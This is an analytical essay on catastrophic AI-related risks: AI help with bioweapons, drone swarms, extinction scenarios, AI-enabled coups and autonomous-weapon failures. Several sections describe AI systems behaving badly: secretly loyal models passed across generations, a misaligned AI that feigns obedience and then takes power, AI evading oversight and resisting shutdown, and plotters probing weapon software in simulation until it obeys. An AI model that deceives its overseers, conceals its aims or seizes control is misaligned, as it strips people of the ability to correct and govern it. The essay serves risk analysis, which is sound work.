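Filters work only on the exchanges they are applied to. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company's biology filters had been missing from contractors' exchanges for 11 months. This isn't evidence that any contractor misused a model, but a contractor who tried to wouldn't have had to defeat the filters. Refusals can be inconsistent too. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts and reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, although most models' scores were steady during a month of tracking in the autumn. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, users can run the model without the developer's filters.

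Some of the people seeking this help are trained researchers. In September Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had disrupted several attempts by researchers to use its models for work that could aid weapons development. The company described five cases and banned accounts. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* also calls the users scientists. Their intentions are uncertain, since much the same research can serve medicine, but people like them come far closer than the Boston students to meeting the fourth premise. State weapons programmes, which Anthropic also worries about, already have laboratories and trained staff.

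### Weapons that spread by themselves

An attacker using an agent that spreads from person to person needs to cause only the first infection, whereas a drone swarm needs a separate unit for each victim. If each infected person infects two others on average, one infection leads to about a million new ones in the twentieth round of transmission.

The reliability of each unit therefore matters much less. Ten drones that each have a 10% chance of success kill one person on average. Ten attempts to start an outbreak, each with the same 10% chance, produce at least one outbreak about 65% of the time if they fail independently, and one may be enough. But if the agent is defective, every attempt will fail, so the accuracy of the advice during development still matters a great deal.

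Stopping half of a drone swarm saves roughly half the victims, but halving the spread of a disease can save nearly everyone, because an outbreak dies out once each case causes fewer than one new case on average. If each case would have caused 1.8 others, halving that to 0.9 is enough, but if it would have caused four, the disease continues to spread. RAND's study of extinction risk includes an engineered pathogen because it can keep spreading without further effort by the attacker, although most outbreaks end long before they reach a scale that could cause extinction.

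Chemical weapons and some biological agents do not spread from person to person. A larger attack with them therefore needs more material and more delivery, as it does with drones, although one release can harm many people. AI help with these weapons could make mass-casualty attacks more likely, but it is a much less direct route to a global catastrophe than AI help with contagious agents.

An attacker has little control over a contagious agent after releasing it. In the terms used for drones, the agent has a destructive function and almost no control function. Nobody can recall it or confine it to one city, and it may kill the attacker's own supporters. It lacks the selectivity that might tempt a government to use drones against a minority, so most states and most terrorist groups have a strong reason to avoid it. This does not deter someone who wants to kill indiscriminately, or someone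 who wrongly believes that their own side is safe. An AI adviser that overstates what a design can do, as testers found Mythos 5.1 did, could encourage that false belief.

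## Whether mass killing could become human extinction

Killing 100,000 people in one city would leave more than 99.99% of humanity alive. According to the scalability argument, an attacker who wants more deaths can buy more weapons. Extending this argument to extinction assumes that the next victim is about as easy to reach as the last. That may be roughly true within a city, but it is false worldwide, because some people live on remote islands, work at polar stations or serve in submarines.

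### Turchin's price for killing everyone

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Alexey Turchin estimated in 2018 what it would cost to kill everyone with drones. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion, multiplied it by $30, the online price of a small camera drone, and assumed that every drone would reach and kill one person. The total was $300 billion, excluding delivery. Turchin thought this was too much even for a superpower and suggested a ceiling of about $100 billion, roughly the cost of the largest military projects. The United States spends around $900 billion a year on its armed forces, so money may be a weaker obstacle than he believed, at least in wartime.

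Turchin then took the usual objections to drone swarms as a global threat and turned each into a condition for the threat to be real:

- A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly aboard larger drones.
- Swarms can get through defences and outnumber the targets that those defences protect.
- Governments build very large swarms that can kill civilians, most likely during an arms race or a world war.
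- Superintelligence arrives at least several years after small, cheap targeting computers.

The price condition is still far from being met. Turchin expected a thousandfold rise in production to make drones about seven times cheaper, bringing the cost down to about $1.30. He relied on a forecast of 67 million consumer drone sales in 2021, but Maas and colleagues put 2020 sales at only about five million. Ukraine has since raised its output to millions of drones a year, but a standard attack drone still costs about $500, fifty times the $10 limit.

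Range is a problem too. The $30 drone flies for about ten minutes and covers a kilometre or two. Turchin thought that tiny fuel engines might extend this to 1,000 kilometres. Drones that recharged from sunlight might manage 10 kilometres a day, but they would take years to cross a continent and could not cross an ocean. Transporting a billion drones would be a huge job, since at 100 grams each they would weigh 100,000 tonnes.

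The condition on superintelligence is there because swarms would matter much less if a more dangerous technology arrived first. If AI improves as fast as Amodei expects, the condition probably won't be met.

Turchin puts the chance that drone swarms cause human extinction at about 1%, but he doesn't derive the figure, so it is best read as a guess. In his scenario, general AI comes late, states build enormous stockpiles of drones, and somebody accidentally orders them to attack all humans. He thinks an arms race could produce far more weapons than anyone needs, as it did with Soviet nuclear weapons. The drones' software could be very simple, because it would only have to find a person, kill them and repeat. The catastrophe would begin with a mistaken order, but it would also require the weapons to work almost perfectly.

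### How many drones would leave nobody alive

Real drones would not be perfect. Suppose that each drone has a chance *p* of killing the person it attacks, that failures are independent, and that the attacker sends *n* drones after every person on Earth. Then

expected survivors = 8.2 billion × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each drone has a 50% chance of killing its target, one drone per person would leave about 4.1 billion people alive, and ten per person would leave about eight million. The expected number of survivors falls below one only at 33 drones per person. That is about 270 billion drones, which would cost about $8 trillion at Turchin's $30 each.

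| Chance of success per drone | Drones per person | Total drones | Cost at $30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 82 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| 50% | 33 | 270 billion | $8 trillion |
| 5% | 446 | 3.7 trillion | $110 trillion |

The last row is closest to the rough success rate in Ukraine, and its cost is about what the world economy produces in a year. Even the 50% case would take Ukraine and Russia more than 10,000 years at their present output.

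With 33 drones per person, the expected number of survivors is below one, but there is still about a 60% chance that somebody survives. One survivor cannot continue the species, though. If humanity needs a few thousand people to recover, 21 drones per person might be enough to cause extinction, because the expected number of survivors would be below 4,000 and they might never find one another.

The calculation also overstates the number of drones needed in one respect, because it sends most of them to people who are already dead. An attacker who could tell who was still alive could send more drones only to them. At a 50% success rate, this would take two drones per death on average, or about 16 billion in total. But the attacker would have to track survivors all over the world and have spare drones within range of each of them.

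### Why more drones may never be enough

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that drones fail independently. A second drone may well succeed if the first had a faulty motor, but it will probably fail too if the victim is behind a steel door. A storm can ground every drone in a region, and an island outside the drones' range is safe from all of them.

Suppose each drone has a 50% chance of killing its target for 99.9% of people, but only a 0.1% chance for the other 0.1%, who are well sheltered or remote. The average success rate is still almost exactly 50%, but 33 drones per person would now leave about eight million survivors instead of one. The attacker would need about 16,000 drones for each protected person to bring the expected number of survivors below one.

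No number of drones can kill everyone if some people are completely out of reach. If 0.01% of humanity is out of reach, 820,000 people survive. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, the weapons must be able to reach all but about one person in two million.

Turchin replies that most protection is temporary. He thinks people could last a few days in a basement, months in a bunker, and six months or more in a nuclear submarine, so drones that could wait would eventually kill most of them. He expects only a few thousand people to have high-quality defences. Attacks on bunkers, warships and similar targets might take hundreds of drones per death, but he estimates they would add only about a billion drones to the total.

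Waiting makes the engineering much harder, though. The drones would have to survive weather for months or years and keep working after the people who maintained them were dead. Turchin himself points out that their moving parts are more fragile than a phone. And remote communities that grow or catch their own food do not have to come out when supplies run low.

### Whether swarms could kill a million people

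A global catastrophe requires far fewer deaths than extinction, although people disagree about how many. *Extinction of the human species* notes that the Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at 10% of the world's population, now about 820 million people. Maas and colleagues set it at a million deaths across several regions, and doubt that swarms will reach even that in the near future.

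One reason is that states have other ways to kill on this scale. Maas and colleagues compare Aguirre's $40 million drone attack with estimated prices for nuclear weapons: $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb, $48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with its three warheads, and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. They also cite a 1969 UN study that put the cost of causing civilian casualties at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons, though these figures are probably badly out of date.

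Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. They add that swarms might be easier to obtain, since they don't require closely controlled materials such as uranium.

Their other main reason was supply, and the war in Ukraine has made much of their evidence out of date. They cited a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence information company, that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Ukraine now makes 2,000 drones in about two hours. They also cited a forecast that consumer drone sales would reach 9.6 million in 2030, and Ukraine's yearly output is already close to that. Jane's was presumably counting larger and more expensive aircraft, but the small size of the military market is no longer a good reason to doubt that enough drones could be made.

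At a 5% success rate, killing a million people would take 20 million drones, a little more than Ukraine and Russia together make in a year. If each drone cost $1,000 with a targeting chip, and delivery doubled the price, the attack would cost $40 billion. A large state could afford that, but it would still have to make the drones fully autonomous, get them into several regions and want to kill a million people this way.

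Some of Maas and colleagues' other doubts have held up better. Insect-sized drones probably lack the power, range and carrying capacity to do much more than reconnaissance. Larger drones could each carry a weapon that kills many people, but the supply of those weapons would then limit the attack. Terrorists would struggle to prepare a global attack without being noticed.

Drones could also do damage indirectly, by attacking shipping canals, internet connection points, nuclear power plants or regions that grow much of the world's food. Maas and colleagues think such attacks could cause widespread chaos, but it is unclear whether they would kill a million people, and an attacker could carry them out without autonomous weapons.

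They conclude that swarms could inflict mass casualties on cities but are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves in the near future. That still seems right, though limits on delivery and motive are now better reasons for it than limits on production.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone by any of three methods, which did not include drone swarms. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

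The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. According to Vermeer, that is too few to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. He expects some people to survive even if an AI launched every warhead. Maas and colleagues mention American Cold War plans that projected up to 600 million casualties, about a fifth of the people then alive.

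Other experts are less sure about nuclear war. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that a commission for the medical journal *The Lancet* examined 17 threats and judged that two had "extinction potential" before 2100. One was nuclear war followed by famine, and the other was malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons. The commission considered both improbable. It put conventional armed conflict, which would presumably include most drone warfare, in a less severe group.

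RAND took pathogens more seriously than nuclear weapons. Vermeer calculates that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He believes AI could probably help bring lethality close to 100%, but that communities would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening. An AI would then have to find those communities and kill them by other means. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that the team could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

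The third method was to heat the planet deliberately. Some people could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the plastic people produce in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The study calls this "a true extinction threat" that could falsify its hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

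This method isn't limited, as drones and pathogens are, by the need to find people, because a remote island heats up along with everywhere else. However, the attacker has to run a vast chemical industry and hide its purpose from governments for a long time.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
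- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. He accepts that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The last may be the hardest to acquire, because data centres need electricity and spare parts, and a catastrophe that killed most people would probably cut off both. A human attacker with drones would face the same problem.

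As of September 2026, AI systems could not yet cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for this finding and says AI systems would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This list overlaps with RAND's but doesn't include surviving without people, since an AI could take control of humanity while people still maintained it.

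### The reply that AI could use other methods

Critics of the RAND study object that a superior intelligence would not be limited to the three methods the study considered. The team was in effect trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. If people can't think of a workable plan, that is only weak evidence that a superintelligence couldn't.

This is a fair limit on what the study can establish, but it doesn't provide a scenario to test. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, as saying that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". This won't surprise people who expect superintelligence to be unpredictable. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the same reporters that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold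 water" and called them science fiction.

The critics' stronger objection is that an AI need not kill everyone at the start. Conquerors usually kill enough people to end resistance and then rule the rest. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, they killed about one in 10,000 people in the Netherlands, and the Dutch army surrendered the same day. An AI that gained control this way could then kill the survivors over any length of time, and could order some people to help kill others.

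The Dutch example exaggerates how easy this would be, since a German army had already invaded and the Dutch government carried on the war from London. Still, the objection weakens RAND's calculation of survivors, which assumes that isolated communities are free to hide and recover. The AI would still have to be competent enough to defeat or deceive every major government and then stay in control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists extinction from misaligned superintelligence separately from misuse by malicious actors. A terrorist with a swarm of simple drones is a very different threat, and the critics' reply gives no reason to think that such a swarm could kill everyone.

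### Drones as part of a wider collapse

Turchin thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe than to cause extinction alone. His main example is a world war in which each side tries to destroy the other completely. Nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, while diseases could spread to remote places. Drones would kill people who had scattered or had only light shelter, and would add to the chaos. He also suggests that drones and disease together would be much harder to defend against than either alone. For instance, people who crowded into a shelter to escape drones might infect one another.

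If drones killed nine out of ten people, about 800 million would be left, roughly the world's population in 1750. Turchin expects humanity to survive that. But he worries that drones combined with other disasters could be enough to cause extinction, or that survivors could lose the technologies they depend on and gradually decline towards extinction.

The RAND study, as quoted in The Sociable, similarly says that a pathogen might not have to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. The study also says that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could follow even if enough people survived at first.

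Combined attacks can also interfere with each other. A nuclear war would destroy many of the factories, ships and launch sites that a drone campaign needed, and a pandemic would kill the people who ran them. A small population also need not die out, since for most of human history there were at most a few million people. Drones could therefore plausibly make a world war deadlier and recovery slower, but they seem much less likely to determine whether anyone survived.

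### What each level of harm requires

At a 5% success rate, the number of drones, the area and the length of the campaign all rise steeply from one level of harm to the next. The durations below are rough judgements.

| Level of harm | Drones needed | Where they must work | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 deaths | 60,000 | Part of a city | Minutes or hours |
| 100,000 deaths | 2 million | A whole city | Hours or days |
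| A million deaths | 20 million | Several regions | Days to years |
| Human extinction | At least 164 billion | Everywhere people live | Probably years |

The figure for extinction assumes that the swarm never wastes a drone on someone already dead and that everyone can be reached. An attacker who wanted to destroy a city could ignore the people who escaped and stop when the drones ran out, but one who wanted extinction would have to keep finding people after most of the easy victims were dead and most of the factories had stopped.

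Other weapons change these requirements but don't remove them. A disease still has to reach isolated communities, and releasing enough heat-trapping gas takes a long industrial effort. A permanent tyranny would require far fewer deaths than extinction, but its rulers would have to stay in power indefinitely.

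## Obedient weapons and permanent rule by a few

To rule permanently, a would-be tyrant needs a force that is strong enough to take power and will never turn against them. Unlike someone trying to cause extinction, they don't need to hunt down the last survivors.

Until now every ruler has depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, desert or change sides. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, and their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite units would not storm the Russian parliament. Machines that always obeyed would remove this check. If neither an uprising nor a foreign army could defeat the machines, whoever commanded them could stay in power indefinitely.

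### Amodei's drone army

Amodei makes a prominent version of this argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He worries more about powerful actors using AI to seize power than about small groups using it to destroy. Weak actors can cause destruction wherever attack is much easier than defence, but seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so that danger comes from the actors who are already strongest.

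He thinks today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow. He imagines a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, with powerful AI controlling them locally and an even more powerful AI coordinating them across the world. It could be "an unbeatable army", able to defeat any military and to suppress dissent by following every citizen. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democracies with advanced AI and about AI companies such as his own.

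Amodei gave a more specific number, ten million drones, in a February 27 interview published in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He asked the interviewer to suppose that one person or a small group coordinated an army of that size, and said the country needed to discuss "who is holding the button and who can say no". He did not oppose such a fleet outright, because a democracy might need one if its enemies had one. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract.

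Ukraine says it makes about ten million drones a year, but putting that many under one person's control would be new. According to DroneXL (2026), the Chinese military demonstrated in January how one operator could direct 200 fixed-wing drones. At that ratio, ten million drones would need 50,000 operators, who could refuse orders. Amodei's scenario therefore depends on AI taking over nearly all of those operators' work, and he told CBS that today's systems are nowhere near reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

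### How a small group could stage a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how someone might gain control of such a force. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can run robots capable of replacing soldiers. They identify three ways this AI would make coups easier. Leaders could replace their staff with AI loyal only to them, developers could build secret loyalties into AI, and a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

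A coup doesn't require a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A force this small can succeed if the rest of the army doesn't resist. But keeping power is harder than taking it. In Gabon, another of their examples, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in the 1960s, and French troops restored him within days.

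The analysis describes four routes to a coup with military AI, and proposes safeguards against each.

| Route | Whom the machines obey | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | A head of state or commander, even when the order is illegal | Divide control among many officers, or require several people to approve an order |
| Secret loyalty | Whoever tampered with the AI, although it appears to serve the military | Audit the AI for hidden aims, and buy from several independent suppliers |
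| Hacking | Whoever breaks in | Use AI to find and fix weaknesses before deploying the weapons widely |
| Secret construction of a new force | Whoever owns the automated factories | Have several government bodies oversee weapons research and factories |

The first route may be the easiest to imagine because it requires no deception. A head of state is often the legal commander of the armed forces and so has a legitimate reason to demand that weapons obey. In a crisis, the military might deploy them before anyone had decided what the weapons should do if the commander's orders conflicted with the law.

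A secret loyalty could start long before AI is used to design weapons. The head of an AI company could order its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to that person, and each generation could pass the loyalty on, down to the one that designs weapons. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues considered this deception basic and easy to discover. Buying from several arms manufacturers would not help if they all used the same company's AI.

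A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues still think the safeguards would prevent many coups, because some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. They also want developers to share the most capable systems with legislators, auditors and other independent groups, so that they have comparable help spotting a plot.

### Why obedience matters more than accuracy

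A mass killer with enough money could tolerate a weapon that failed 95% of the time. Someone trying to seize power could also tolerate many drones that crashed or missed, but not many that disobeyed. If 5% of a force of ten million drones took orders from a rival, the rival would have 500,000 armed drones. Even drones that held fire could ruin a coup, because coups often succeed by convincing everyone that resistance is hopeless.

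Soldiers have different consciences and information, so some may refuse when others obey. Drones running the same software would probably all obey or all refuse. A well-designed refusal mechanism could therefore stop a coup at once, which few individual soldiers could do, but a single flaw in it could give the usurper control of the whole force.

A usurper could also look for that flaw in advance. A general who asks his officers whether they would fire on parliament risks arrest, but someone with a copy of the weapons' software could try the order thousands of times in simulation, changing the wording and the scenario until the software complied. Davidson and colleagues expect plotters with a lot of computing power to search for persuasive arguments in this way.

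If a misaligned AI only pretended to obey, a coup could succeed until the AI took power for itself, so disobedience wouldn't necessarily leave people free. A few people could rule permanently only if the AI kept obeying them as their aims and circumstances changed.

### Weapons that can refuse

At present, people are responsible for checking that an attack is legal, and the weapon follows instructions. Davidson and colleagues think autonomous weapons should sometimes refuse an order even when a military leader insists it is lawful. They also suggest, more tentatively, that such weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave any uprising to human troops.

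The possibility of a coup sharpens the dilemma about weapons that can disobey. If an army can always override its weapons' refusals, so can a usurper. If it cannot, it needs another way to stop the weapons when the AI's judgement is wrong. It could allow them to refuse only by holding fire and, as has also been proposed, keep a separate off-switch that does not depend on that judgement. But whoever held the switch during a coup could use it to disable units still loyal to the government, so several people would probably have to share control of it.

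It is also hard to specify which orders a weapon should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the law is on their side. Davidson and colleagues consider three ways to resolve unclear cases, and find a problem with each:

- The AI could follow what the authors of its rules meant, but the authors could then have intentions that nobody else knew about.
- It could defer to a committee, but the committee could then stage the coup.
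- It could judge for itself what the text reasonably means, but it might accept a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

AI may also be easier to deceive than soldiers, who hear news from people outside the army. A plotter could tell the weapons that parliament had already resigned, or train them on a false account of recent events. An enemy could try to make the weapons refuse to attack a lawful target by faking signs that it was a hospital.

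Weapons that refuse orders also raise a practical problem, because somebody would have to write their rules before knowing what the next war will look like. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, raised a similar objection to a supplier's terms of use. The online magazine Pirate Wires quotes him as saying that he couldn't know every exception for a department of three million people.

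Dividing control among people avoids some of these problems. If no officer could command more than 1,000 drones, deploying a force of ten million would require 10,000 officers to cooperate. This seems more promising than teaching a machine to recognise a coup, at least for orders that don't have to take effect within seconds. But it would slow the force down, and it would work as a check only if enough officers were willing to refuse orders.

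### How often people refuse

Soldiers' willingness to refuse orders to attack civilians has been an unreliable safeguard. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the roughly 500 men stepped forward at first. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led his army into the city.

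Other refusals have changed history. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

These cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that troops are more likely to hold back when the victims are their compatriots and the government looks weak. If so, soldiers' refusal to shoot gives minorities and foreigners little protection, and obedient weapons would remove less of a barrier to genocide than to seizing power. A soldier who expects the government to fall also has a self-interested reason not to shoot for it, which an obedient machine would not have.

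Even so, rulers who rely on human soldiers can last a long time. The Kim family has governed North Korea since 1948. Obedient weapons would remove one threat to such a government, that its soldiers might refuse orders, but no such refusal has brought down the Kims.

### Supply and foreign rivals

A drone army would still depend on people for a long time. Suppose each drone can follow somebody for half an hour and then has to recharge for an hour. Watching one person constantly would take three drones, so watching a country of 100 million people would take 300 million, which is more than 15 years of Ukraine's and Russia's combined output. A ruler would probably watch people through phones and cameras and send drones only after suspects. That would take far fewer drones, but people would still have to supply them with electricity and spare parts and repair them.

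Workers who supply what armed machines need can strike or sabotage the machines. Davidson and colleagues answer that a ruler could replace these workers with AI too. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that within 20 years AIs will make up 99% of the workforce in the military, government and private companies. If he is right, a ruler's dependence on workers could largely disappear. Until then, a ruler might use armed machines to force people to work, but it is hard to force a skilled engineer to do honest work on software that few others understand.

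Foreign states are another obstacle, particularly those with nuclear weapons. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would work against a country with far better AI, because that country might find hidden submarines or disrupt the satellites that detect launches. A government might also hesitate to start a nuclear war over a drone attack, even one that could conquer it. He isn't sure of any of this, and no one has tested it. His argument is strongest if one country gets far ahead and uses its AI to build still better AI, so that the others never catch up.

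Amodei points out that a balance of power might not save people from tyranny either. The world could divide into several autocracies, none able to conquer the others but each able to repress its own population. This scenario doesn't require an unbeatable army, but every major power would have to become an autocracy and stay one, even though each would have reasons to help its rivals' opponents.

### Whether "permanent" is justified

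Rulers also die, and a force that obeys one person must then obey someone else. Heirs may fight over the succession, and a small group that shares control may split much sooner. Davidson and colleagues suggest that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. But after the leaders died, the machines would be obeying nobody alive. They would be like a weapon that keeps fighting after a peace treaty, but they would also have to maintain themselves and adapt to new opponents without drifting from their original aims.

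Even a small yearly chance of collapse makes very long rule unlikely. If a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, it has about a 50% chance of falling within 69 years and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. At 0.1% a year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 37%.

But the risk might not stay constant. If it began at 1% and each year's risk was 1% smaller than the last, the regime would have about a 37% chance of never falling, because the yearly risks would add up to a finite total. A ruler whose surveillance and weapons kept improving might reduce the risk in roughly this way, at least the risk from internal enemies. Past dictatorships are a poor guide because none had soldiers who could not refuse orders, but none has come close to permanence either. The argument that such a regime could last for generations is therefore much stronger than the argument that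 it could last forever.

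## Arguments from malfunction: errors, escalation and false alarms

A swarm that kills a city's people and a drone army that keeps a tyrant in power are dangerous because they work as their users intend. An older set of arguments about military AI concerns machines that do something their users did not want. Weapons might attack the wrong targets, automated forces might start fighting before anyone could stop them, AI might contribute to a mistaken nuclear launch, or a misaligned AI might gain control of weapons. All four cases involve a failure of control, but the weapons must still work to cause the destruction.

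### Target errors

Scharre's 2016 study of operational risk assumes that an autonomous weapon can do its basic job lawfully under most conditions. An army would hardly deploy one that failed all the time. The argument then has roughly these premises:

1. The weapon works well enough for an army to use it widely.
2. Sooner or later it meets conditions that nobody tested.
3. In those conditions it attacks the wrong people or objects.
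4. Nobody stops it before it has done serious damage.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Scharre cites studies that found 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of ordinary software, and 0.1 to 0.5 after the most rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the best rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most are presumably harmless, but engineers cannot test every combination of conditions to find the harmful ones.

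Two real cases involved the American Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 24 a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly also failed, as it had in many training exercises. A human operator had to approve the shot, and did. Both crew members died, and an Army investigation later criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question".

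The Army then kept its Patriots on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On April 2 a battery showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready", either unaware that it was in automatic mode or forgetting that in this mode it would fire at once. The battery's missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. By 2016 investigators still could not explain why the missile had followed that aircraft.

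Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that Army investigators called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. With 60 batteries monitoring that many sorties, there were millions of chances for a mistake, so even a very unlikely one was likely to happen eventually.

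The two cases also count against the idea that human approval prevents target errors, since a person approved one shot and unintentionally triggered the other. Scharre claims only that people limit the damage. Crews halted the Patriots after each incident, but a fully autonomous version could have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

An error can also spread further when the weapon has more freedom. The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy drone both attack radars. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that somebody has chosen, while a Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same flaw in their targeting software, the Harpy would be much more likely to come across something it should not attack. A reusable drone with several missiles could make the same mistake several times in one flight.

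### One fault in ten thousand weapons

Suppose an army sends out 10,000 autonomous drones, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, about 100 drones will attack the wrong target, and the total will nearly always be between 70 and 130. A commander can plan for that many errors and compare it with the number soldiers would make.

Now suppose the drones never go wrong individually, but there is a 1% chance that a shared fault misdirects the whole fleet. The average is still 100 wrong strikes, but 99 times out of 100 there are none, and the other time there are 10,000.

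A common-mode failure of this kind is also harder to discover in advance. If each drone independently errs 1% of the time, 300 test flights have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. If the fault appears only under one unusual condition, the tests will miss it unless they happen to include that condition. Eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. No test had revealed that the crossing would cause this. The failure endangered the pilots, but a similar fault in targeting software could endanger many other people.

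Scharre argues that human armies have some natural protection, because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same way. This seems right for mistakes like misreading a radar screen, but less so for mistakes passed down the chain of command. One false intelligence report can mislead an entire army, and the Patriot crews shared a habit of trusting their equipment too much. Still, soldiers can see what they have done and warn one another, so a mistake they share is more likely to end early than one shared by machines.

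The size of the fleet limits the harm. If each drone can kill at most one person, a fault in all 10,000 kills at most 10,000 people. The war in Ukraine suggests a success rate of 5%, at which the fault would kill about 500. An army that raised its drones' success rate from 5% to 50% would make the same fault ten times as deadly. Better weapons make a targeting fault less likely only if their control function also improves. The worst case is a mass-casualty event, which would become a global catastrophe only if it started a larger war.

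### Escalation too fast to stop

The argument from escalation is that a small clash could grow into a larger war. It depends on the assumptions that rival automated forces operate close together during a crisis, that they react to each other unpredictably and too fast for people to intervene, and that the fighting doesn't stop by itself.

The first assumption is plausible because autonomous patrols would be attractive in a crisis. They risk no pilots and can defend themselves if an enemy jams their communications. But Scharre points out that an army that sends an armed, fully autonomous drone on patrol may be delegating to it the decision to start hostilities. The drone might attack a legitimate military target while its government was trying to avoid a war.

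In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre argues that when autonomous weapons fight each other, each side has a reason to make its weapons faster and less predictable. An army wants to know how its own weapons will behave, but an enemy can easily exploit a weapon that follows clear rules. Neither side wants to build in a pause, because the pause would be a weakness.

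Human supervision may add little at that speed. People working with computers have played better chess than computers alone, but Scharre notes that this advantage disappears when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. In such games the human may even make the computer's play worse.

The usual analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the official report, an algorithm completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted and drove prices down. Other researchers dispute this account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said the trader's conduct was partly responsible for the crash. If so, the crash was partly the result of misuse, because the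 trader had exploited the predictable behaviour of other people's programs.

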